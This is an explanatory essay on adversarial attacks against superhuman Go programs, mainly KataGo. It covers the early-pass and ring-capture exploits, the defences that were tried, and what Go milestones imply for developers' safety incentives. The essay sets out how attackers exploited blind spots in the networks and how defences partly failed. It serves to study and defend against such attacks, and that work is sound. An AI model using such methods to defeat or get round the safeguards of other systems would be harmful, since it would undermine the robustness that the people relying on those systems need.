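A game milestone usually records how well a program plays against strong opponents, which is little evidence of how badly it might play against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, against such an opponent. KataGo learned through self-play, using a method much like AlphaZero's.

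An attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but not to the network's internal connections. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

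The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it surrounded and captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used enough search to play far better than any human. When KataGo examined about 10 million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

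The attacker could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals, but it was so bad at ordinary Go that it lost to amateurs.

People could also copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players used the strategy against Tencent's Fine Art and against ELF OpenGo, the copy of AlphaZero's method that Yuandong Tian's team at Facebook had built.

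Nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaGo this way, but Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a private replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched a moderate amount, so the weakness seems to come from something these programs share.

### How later defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The third replaced the usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer.

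| Go program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
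| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows do not show a steady trend, because the attackers differed too. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, gives the two December 2023 results, which show how much extra search could help. At a lower level of search, another attacker beat the December 2023 program in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

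The nine rounds made KataGo good at resisting attacks it had already faced, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much compute as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move. The defence had some effect, since the attacker won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. KataGo's developer pointed out in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that the new attack still used a ring, as did the attack on the vision transformer. The program had to learn almost every variation of the ring separately, whereas a person who learns to watch for it can recognise it in many shapes.

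Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little compute. Finding the next attack took 18 times as much in the nine rounds. They suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see a strategy that its own style of play ignores. Self-play may still be useful for defence when one side specialises in attacking. *GPT-Red* (2026) used this kind of self-play to make language models harder to trick.

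These results suggest that game milestones give developers poor incentives for safety. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. A developer who wants to beat a world champion has little reason to look for such weaknesses, and even less after winning. OpenAI did better than most when it let the public play against its Dota program.

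A different milestone could reward caution. Tseng and colleagues suggest judging a program partly by how much compute someone needs to train an opponent that beats it. The KataGo of 2022 did badly by that measure, because the ring attacker took only 14% as much compute to train as KataGo did. Companies could compete on this measure as they do on win rates. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so a good result at Go wouldn't show that a company's other systems were safe.

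### A harmless outlet for rivalry?

If AI companies are going to compete anyway, it may be better for them to compete at games. A Dota bot can't hurt anyone outside the game, and a mistake at Go only embarrasses its developer. There seems to be no documented case of a developer skipping a safety step to win a game. The closest example is Facebook's Go paper, which was apparently rushed, but the only harm was a few errors in the wording.

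However, developers of game-playing systems had very little safety testing to skip. OpenAI had no reason to check whether its Dota bot could help someone make a weapon, so the lack of cases where it skipped such tests doesn't show how it would behave when testing mattered. The reports of shortened tests concern general-purpose models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut safety testing of these models from months to days.

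Contrary to another assumption of the outlet argument, what OpenAI learned from games affected its other work. The Dota project led OpenAI to raise its estimate of the compute it needed, and Brockman used the bot's success to argue for a much larger organisation. Some methods and people later moved to language models. If the staff fears that Zilis described were typical, the project also made the people trying to build AGI think it was closer. That could have made them more careful or more anxious to build it first, and her email doesn't show which.

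Safety researchers also benefited from games, at little cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage. A month later, Sutskever requested more GPUs, at a cost of up to $12 million. The safety experiments required a game with a reliable score, but not a champion to beat or a rival. Researchers could have done nearly all of this work without any race for milestones, so its benefits are a good reason to study games but do little to justify competing over them.
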